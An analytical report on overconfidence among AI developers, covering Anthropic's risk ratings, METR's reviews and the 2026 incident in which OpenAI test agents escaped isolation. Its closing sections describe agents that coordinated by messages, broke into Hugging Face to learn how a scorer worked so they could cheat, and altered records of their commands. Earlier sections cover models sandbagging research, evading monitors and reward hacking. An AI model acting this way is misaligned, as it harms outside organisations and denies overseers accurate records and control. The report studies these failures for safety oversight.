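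If Marks is right about executives, they may be knowingly accepting a risk rather than overestimating how safe their companies are. But he may have been thinking of senior researchers, and an executive could fear future AI while being overconfident about the model the company is testing now. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is unusually specific, but it covers AI from all developers, so it doesn't show whether he thinks Anthropic is safe.

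*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, shows that concern extends well beyond a few sources. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so at least some leaders shared the concern. But people could have signed because they distrusted either their own company or its rivals.

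Similar complaints go back several years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. The report draws on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of four leading developers. One employee feared that their company could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon.

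### Why testimony is not a survey

Worried people are more likely to contact a journalist. Suppose 5% of a company's staff think its executives are out of touch, and they are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to talk to reporters. Their share of the reporters' sources would be:

(0.05 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) = 51%

If half of the staff held that view, the share would be 95%. In both cases a reporter would hear the complaint from most sources, so testimony like this can't show whether a small minority or half the company holds the view. Gladstone's chief executive described its project as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe, and such a project will hear more from worried researchers than from satisfied ones.

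Safety researchers are also prominent among those who speak publicly, and they may be more worried than other staff, perhaps because they know more about the dangers or because they were already worried when they chose the job. Their opinions deserve attention either way, but can't substitute for the opinions of the engineers who train the models.

Financial incentives, however, discourage staff from speaking candidly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Even a 5% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which is enough to keep many people quiet. Equity can also affect what staff believe, and making a survey anonymous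 doesn't correct for that.

Despite these biases, testimony from a single engineer can reveal a specific failure that no questionnaire would have asked about, and investigators can then check it. Testimony is much less useful for measuring how common an opinion is, or how far executives' estimates of risk differ from their staff's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Fear of retaliation became a bigger problem in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their roles. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, that July. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

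OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang wrote that the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) adds that Wang said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni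 said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the alleged violations. The two sides may agree on some of the facts but disagree about what the rules allowed. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage frank answers, because employees who don't know what their colleagues were dismissed for can't be sure which conversations about safety are permitted.

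The three wrote in a joint letter that current employees were "afraid to speak". They have a grievance against OpenAI, and nobody seems to have measured how afraid employees were. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since Axios found more than two dozen sources for its article the following month, but people who are afraid to object in a meeting may prefer to talk to a journalist anonymously.

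A survey after the dismissals could be misleading without an earlier one for comparison. Even with one, a rise in OpenAI's average safety rating could mean that staff had become more confident or just more careful about what they say, so the survey would also need questions that detect fear of answering candidly.

### Designing a usable survey

An independent body should run the survey. Developers have accepted something similar before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR review non-public evidence for a report on the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. A survey needs stricter terms, because a company that can veto disclosure can hide a bad result. The companies should agree to publication before anyone answers, and tell staff in writing that taking part doesn't breach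 confidentiality. A university might be better than METR for running the survey at OpenAI, where staff may now think that talking to METR is risky.

The administrator needs a full staff list, including contractors, to invite people at random and calculate the response rate. Suppose 48% reply, as in the survey of American nuclear plants, and 30% of those who reply say they have hidden a safety concern. The share among everyone invited could be from 14%, if no one else has hidden one, to 66%, if everyone else has. With a 90% response rate, the range would be 27% to 37%.

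Agree-or-disagree statements would be hard to validate. The nuclear researchers could compare 63 plants, but with only six AI companies, a correlation between survey scores and later incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Probability questions avoid this problem because researchers can check the answers within one company. For example, the survey could ask for the chance that, by 30 June 2027, one of the company's agents will enter another organization's computers without permission.

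Suppose staff forecast ten such events and three happen. The results might look like this:

| Group | Average forecast | Overconfidence score | Chance of three or more events if the forecast is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives | 5% | 0.8 | 1% |
| Other staff | 15% | 0.3 | 18% |
| Safety teams | 30% | 0 | 62% |

This would be strong evidence against the executives' forecasts but weak evidence against those of other staff. A gap in ordinary safety ratings, like those at BP's refineries, can't by itself show which group is right. The calculation assumes the events are independent, so the questions should cover different kinds of failure, not ten consequences of one badly secured test system. Outsiders with access to the company's incident records should decide what happened.

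The survey could detect fear by asking staff whether their colleagues worry about reprisals, as the survey on the Deepwater Horizon did. The largest companies could add a list experiment.

Repeating the survey every six months would add more forecasts to check and show how opinions change after events such as the dismissals. The survey should also follow people who leave. If 20% of staff are worried and half of them resign, the worried share falls to 11% without anyone becoming less worried. Coxon's resignation would have made Anthropic's average look slightly better.

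### Too few executives

The survey should report executives, safety teams and other staff separately, which raises the question of how many people each group needs. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 64. If 48% reply, researchers must invite about 134 people per group.

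For probabilities, researchers should compare logarithms, as the overconfidence score does, and offer "less than 1 in 100,000" as the lowest answer so that nobody answers zero. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, the required numbers are:

| Gap in standard deviations | Ratio between the groups' typical estimates | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 64 |
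| 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 316 | 4 |

A survey could therefore detect a gap as large as the one between NASA's managers and its engineers with only a few people in each group. A threefold gap is harder to detect, because most executive teams have far fewer than 64 members. Even with an unlimited number of other staff, the survey would need 32 executives to detect a gap of half a standard deviation. With 12 executives and 1,000 other staff, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, or a factor of 6.5.

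The best solution is to survey every executive. If all 12 answer, the results cover the whole team and have no sampling error. Researchers need a significance test to generalize to other executives, but not to report what these 12 think. Asking several questions on each topic would reduce the effect of a careless answer.

Researchers could also combine results from several companies. Six teams of 12 would provide 72 executives, and comparing each team with its own company's staff would give an average gap for the industry. Surveying the same 12 executives six times would not be equivalent to surveying 72, because each person's answers would be closely related. Adding vice-presidents would enlarge the group, but it could hide overconfidence at the top if vice-presidents are closer to the technical work than the executives above them.

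Small groups are also hard to keep anonymous. If 11 executives estimate a 1% risk and one estimates 40%, colleagues can tell from the average that somebody dissented, and may guess who. Publishing the median would protect the dissenter, but readers wouldn't learn that anyone had disagreed. Executives need anonymity less than junior staff do, so a board could instead require them to sign forecasts for specific dates and have an outsider keep the forecasts sealed until those dates pass.

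## AI developers' risk ratings compared with reviews and later findings

Sealed forecasts from executives would show what an AI developer believes about its own safety. The best public substitute is the risk report, in which a developer assesses how likely its models are to contribute to catastrophic harm. Anthropic has published several since October 2025. Outsiders can compare its ratings with METR's reviews and with failures Anthropic found later, although most of the ratings are expressed in words rather than as probabilities.

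### Four ratings of misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend and would reject. It might quietly spoil safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4 as very low, but "not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

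Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating for similar reasons. It also rated the risk from AI that automates research "very low", the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) called the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but the model was also much more capable, worked more autonomously and was better at getting around restrictions. The company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It didn't think these were dangerous yet, but thought the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models. It also said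 that when it first let staff use Mythos Preview, "we were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". That is close to an admission of overconfidence, although Anthropic didn't say what level of risk it had assumed.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Senior staff had argued both for and against the increase.

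Ord and colleagues recommend raising a risk rating to account for the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic could not consistently have rated the total risk "very low" anyway. It had rated one component, deliberately caused misalignment, as low, and a total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

Rising ratings aren't by themselves evidence of overconfidence, because the later ones covered more capable models. Anthropic's definition of the risk also changed, from contributing to "catastrophic" outcomes in February to contributing to "significantly harmful" ones in April. The later category may be wider.

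### METR's reviews

METR reached these conclusions about five of Anthropic's ratings:

| Anthropic's rating | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage, October 2025: very low but not negligible | Agreed, but thought some supporting conclusions might be overconfident |
| Sabotage, February 2026: very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February 2026: very low | Agreed, but not on the evidence Anthropic presented |
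| Misalignment, August 2026: low | Agreed as a best guess, but wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Automated research, August 2026: low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR agreed with the rating every time, but often for different reasons from Anthropic's.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mainly disputes Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a bad goal, especially if training had put pressure on its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. The review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, so the final versions understate how much the two organizations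 disagreed at first.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognized a test. METR also said it would have been less confident in the risk rating if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that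 appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

A forecaster who rates a risk "very low" on the basis of a poor survey can be right and still have been overconfident. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it left out, in which case the fault was in its published argument.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew a similar distinction in METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the rating will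 become less accurate as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

The August dispute about automated research was over whether AI doing the research had doubled the pace of AI progress, a threshold Anthropic treats as an early warning. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

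METR's agreement is weaker support than a second, fully independent estimate would be. Its October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Those ties could soften METR's conclusions, but they also make its criticisms more credible, since a friendly reviewer has little reason to invent faults.

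### Reasoning exposed to the graders

Some of Anthropic's safeguards had already failed when it published its ratings. One was meant to keep models' chains of thought, or written reasoning, honest. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and software rewards good results. Developers try to hide the chain of thought from that software because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns rewards and leave out whatever would look bad. That would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

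In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward software in about 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and some science problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, whose risk Anthropic had rated in February.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier errors of this kind: a miscommunication affecting Opus 4 and another technical error affecting Opus 4.6. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the Opus 4.6 error.

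The August report contained new estimates, which Mowshowitz quotes:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, possibly because the new estimates count only the episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Mowshowitz treats the new estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing that almost all of them were gone.

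Suppose a developer announces three times that it has fixed a problem, and each time finds another instance. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance that the next announcement will also prove wrong at:

(failures + 1) ÷ (announcements + 2) = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

The rule doesn't account for anything the developer has learned, so 80% is probably too high for a developer that has rebuilt its process. But the developer should have to show what it changed before anyone believes its fourth announcement.

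It is less clear how much the exposure raised the risk. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the cases with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic later concluded that the exposure had probably made this model's reasoning harder to monitor. A 3.8% success rate is low, so the risk rating could still be right. But Anthropic's main argument is that its models can't do much in secret, and the errors damaged one of the best ways of checking that.

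### Eleven months without biological filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, separate programs that block conversations about making biological weapons. The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors chat with models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

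A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have let reviewers notice the problem, so the absence of alarms was no evidence that the filters were working.

Anthropic later used a Claude model to search every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 random ones from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but concluded that other similar problems were more likely than it had thought.

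In February, when the gap had been open for about nine months, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company now says the rating should have been "low", and that it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. This omission is like leaving floods out of a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment. The February rating is the clearest case of overconfidence in Anthropic's published ratings, because the revision covers the same models at the same date and so can't be due to the models improving. Anthropic volunteered the correction, which makes dishonesty a less likely explanation for the original rating.

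The size of the error depends on the probabilities that "very low" and "low" stand for. If "very low" is 1 in 10,000 and "low" is 1 in 1,000, the February rating has an overconfidence score of 1.0. If "low" is instead 1 in 5,000, the score is 0.3.

### Models that quietly underperform

Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could do harm begins with "sandbagging" on safety research, or quietly doing poor work. Mowshowitz describes a mild case from the August report, in which staff asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and staff learned this only three days later, when they reviewed its notebook.

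Sandbagging is hard to detect on tasks that a model usually fails anyway. Suppose a model completes 20% of difficult coding tasks when developers describe them as research to make AI more capable, but only 12% when they describe them as safety research. No single failure would stand out, so researchers would have to compare many matched tasks to see the pattern. By the standard sample-size formula, they would need about 330 independent tasks under each description for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Monitors that read the model's work could detect sandbagging more easily if the work contained obvious signs, such as a written plan to fail.

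Mowshowitz thinks Claude had some reason to be wary of Anthropic's request, but he also thinks a model that refuses a task should do so openly. Otherwise, a developer may mistake weak results for the model's best effort.

If a developer's monitors raise no alarms, that is weak evidence that a model is doing its best, unless the developer knows how often those monitors catch sandbagging. Outside testers have found gaps in developers' monitoring.

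### Ratings from other developers

Other developers' best-known ratings measure how much harm a model could do without safeguards, not how likely that harm is once safeguards are in place. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI classifies a model's capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity as "High" or "Critical" if they pass certain thresholds, and each level requires safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "critical capability levels". A company can therefore classify a model correctly and still overrate its own safety.

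METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a common assessment. It is a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. An evaluator that asks several companies the same questions can compare them more fairly than they can compare themselves.

The Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades for safety in its AI Safety Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The judges grade policies, practices and disclosures, but they don't estimate the chance of an accident or check whether a company's past predictions came true. A company with good policies could therefore earn the top grade and still be the most overconfident because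 it trusts those policies too much, while a company with a D might judge its own risks accurately.

### Why nobody can score "very low"

A researcher who wanted to score Anthropic's ratings would first have to convert them from words to probabilities. Mowshowitz points out that "very low" seems to have no strict definition separating it from "low" or "medium". Two of the company's executives could agree on "very low" while one means 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million.

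Numerical ratings alone would not be enough to measure overconfidence, because the worst catastrophe might leave no one to score them, and a record without accidents is weak evidence when accidents are rare. If "very low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the true risk was 1 in 100, a year without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely, compared with 99.99% if the rating were correct.

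The event that Anthropic's misalignment ratings cover is also unusually hard to observe. The company is mainly concerned with actions that would greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe, and gives a 50% increase as an example. If a model spoiled a safety experiment this year and raised the chance of a disaster in 2035 from 2% to 3%, there would most likely still be no disaster. If there were one, nobody could easily tell whether the spoiled experiment had contributed.

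In August, Anthropic published probability estimates for one threat, an attack with new kinds of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that a given group would try to develop them at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Ten such groups would produce the overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

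The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, but the estimate is still more useful than a one-word rating because readers can see which step they disagree with. Mowshowitz, for example, calls the estimate for accidental or deliberate use far too low. Readers can also see that a group confident of success would be more likely to try, which would mean the steps aren't independent.

### Claims that can be checked by a date

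Developers could break a rating into smaller claims that come true or fail within months, and give a probability for each. Anthropic's August argument already has a suitable structure. It divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each type as:

chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The company then supports its ratings for these parts with numbered claims. Few of them have a probability or a date, but several could be rewritten so that they do. For example:

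| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
| --- | --- |
| The next training run will expose reasoning in fewer than 1% of episodes | Search the complete training logs |
| Biological filters cover every route by which contractors reach a model | Send test requests through each route |
| Monitors catch at least 90% of planted sabotage | Have an outside team plant it |
| Models do equally well on matched safety and capability research | Compare their scores |

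Suppose a developer gives each claim a 5% chance of proving false within six months, and two of the four do. It expected 0.2 failures and had two, which gives an overconfidence score of 1.0. If the forecasts had been right and the claims were independent, the chance of two or more failures would have been about 1.4%. Researchers could also calculate a Brier score. The developer would have to write the claims in advance, because the first two resemble failures that have already happened, and scoring past developers on them would rely on hindsight.

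Some claims matter much more than others. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong abilities to act in secret, many of its other claims would fail as well. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the models lack those abilities and 1 in 1,000 if they have them. With a 10% chance that they have them, the total is:

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = about 1 in 9,200

That is 11 times the figure for models without secret abilities, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that one claim is false. An outside evaluator with time for only one test should therefore test that claim.

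The wording of a claim also has to stay fixed until the claim is checked. In August, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but anyone scoring Anthropic's earlier claims should use the old wording.

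Bad scores on such claims would be a strong reason to distrust a developer's more ambitious claims, but good scores wouldn't prove that it had judged the risk of catastrophe correctly. A company could be excellent at predicting leaks in its training software and still be wrong about what a much more capable model will do.

### What a clean check is worth

Developers often support a rating by saying that they looked for a problem and found none. As with a design review, this is reassuring only if the check was likely to find the problem. Let p be the chance of a flaw before the check and d the chance that the check would detect it. If the check never raises a false alarm, then:

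chance of a flaw after a clean check = p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the chance of a flaw is 10% before a check, and a check that detects 90% of flaws finds none, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the check detects only half of flaws, the chance falls to 5.3%. If it can't detect them at all, as when the contractors' traffic bypassed both the filters and the logs, the chance stays at 10%, however many months pass without an alarm.

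Checks sometimes miss problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion.

Developers can estimate d by planting problems. In April, Anthropic did this for a key part of the system that monitors training, using realistic "reward hacks", tricks by which a model earns a reward without properly doing the task. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to treat them as severe. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, with up to 50 attempts each and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these evaded detection. If the same share applies to all the hacks the monitor first caught, its detection rate for hacks rewritten to evade it was about 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and a clean result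 would leave a 4.9% chance of a flaw.

Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. That seems fair for current models. Both figures may still be too high for unforeseen problems, since the company could plant only the kinds of hacks it already knew about.

A second check helps most if it can find flaws the first one misses. If two independent checks each detect half of all flaws and neither finds one, a 10% chance of a flaw falls to 5.3% after the first check and 2.7% after the second. If both rely on reading the same chain of thought, and training has taught the model to leave things out of it, the second check might add nothing and the chance would stay at 5.3%.

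### Do candid companies look worse?

Almost everything known about the exposed reasoning and the missing filters comes from Anthropic itself. The Next Web reported in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. A company that searches hard for its failures and publishes them may therefore look more careless than one that does neither:

published failures = actual failures × share found × share published

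Suppose one company has 20 failures, finds half of them and publishes 80% of those it finds. Another has 40, finds a quarter and publishes 10% of those. The public will hear of eight failures at the first company and only one at the second, even though the second had twice as many failures. Mowshowitz, who criticizes many of Anthropic's arguments, viewed the company slightly more favourably after its August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

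Counting published failures is therefore a poor way to rank AI developers, and these cases do not show that Anthropic is more overconfident than its rivals. The objection is much weaker against comparing a company's rating with its own later findings. Anthropic's February rating for biological weapons would have been just as wrong if the company had never found the gap or had kept it secret.

Even when developers disclose their mistakes, comparing their ratings with later findings can give a biased result. People usually investigate a safeguard because they suspect it has failed, and risk reports seldom discuss filters that worked better than expected. Most known corrections raise the estimated risk, partly because developers look for failures. Even a perfectly calibrated company would have some bad surprises. If it rates 100 risks at 1% each, it should expect about one of them to happen,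 and that one will get the attention. A fair test needs the full list of claims, including those that proved correct, so that researchers can calculate how often the company was wrong.

Anthropic's disclosure is also incomplete. The company asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the August report. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but the incident remained secret.

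Regulators could reduce the penalty for disclosing failures by requiring every frontier developer to run the same checks and publish all the results, including those that find no problems, along with the checks' estimated detection rates. Until then, reviewers should grade a company that publishes no failures as unknown rather than safe.

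## What the 2026 AI incident investigations show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during company tests of the agents' hacking ability. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Both companies published long accounts of the incidents, which researchers can code for overconfidence as they would an accident file.

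### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They should have been working separately and without internet access. Instead, they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

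| Date | Event | Who knew | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody | None |
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call responders | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
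| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service | Responders and their leaders | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Response leaders, who had not grasped that agents were communicating | To continue testing with the rebuilt service |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Security staff | They began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

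The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had already worked out that agents were using the service to send messages and move around the network. From this they could have seen that the agents were not isolated as intended, even without predicting an attack on another company.

OpenAI responded more seriously on 5 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, restricted what they could ask the service to do, and told the service's manufacturer about a flaw. But it treated the problem mainly as a compromised service, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

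OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff connected this activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when some of the credentials they had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

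It is unclear how much the leaders knew when testing resumed. After OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut down the operation in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the message board had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Both accounts could be true if responders knew about the messages but their leaders did not. If the leaders knew, their decision to resume testing is much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

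### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames missing safeguards. The company had switched off some protections to measure the models' full hacking ability, and relied on the isolated test environment to contain them. It had tested that environment, but the agents found unknown flaws. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they did not run on these tests.

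Another cause was the choice of tasks. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had suggested that some were impossible. OpenAI nevertheless gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can use. The 198 unsolved problems accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended.

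OpenAI admits that it handled early warnings badly, but its two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how badly. The shorter post concedes a mistake by saying that some signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

The company has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts from its monitors, responders must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

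OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, faster alerts would not have solved the whole problem, because staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

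The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The investigators found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, in case it rejected answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating of this kind.

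In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had interfered with the evidence by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Unlike refinery equipment, AI agents can sometimes alter the records of their own actions, so investigators of AI incidents have an extra reason to want copies of logs stored where the agents could never access them.

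### What the inquiry left out

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the inquiry's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore covered what the agents did after testing resumed but included almost nothing about the decisions that let it resume.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, six about the agents and their instructions and one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators interviewed nine researchers to understand the agents and the data, not to establish who had dismissed which warning. Nearly everything public about the decisions in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI.

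The evidence about the agents had gaps too. The investigators could not run the main model. They also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They spot-checked its work and found errors, and they expect others remain.

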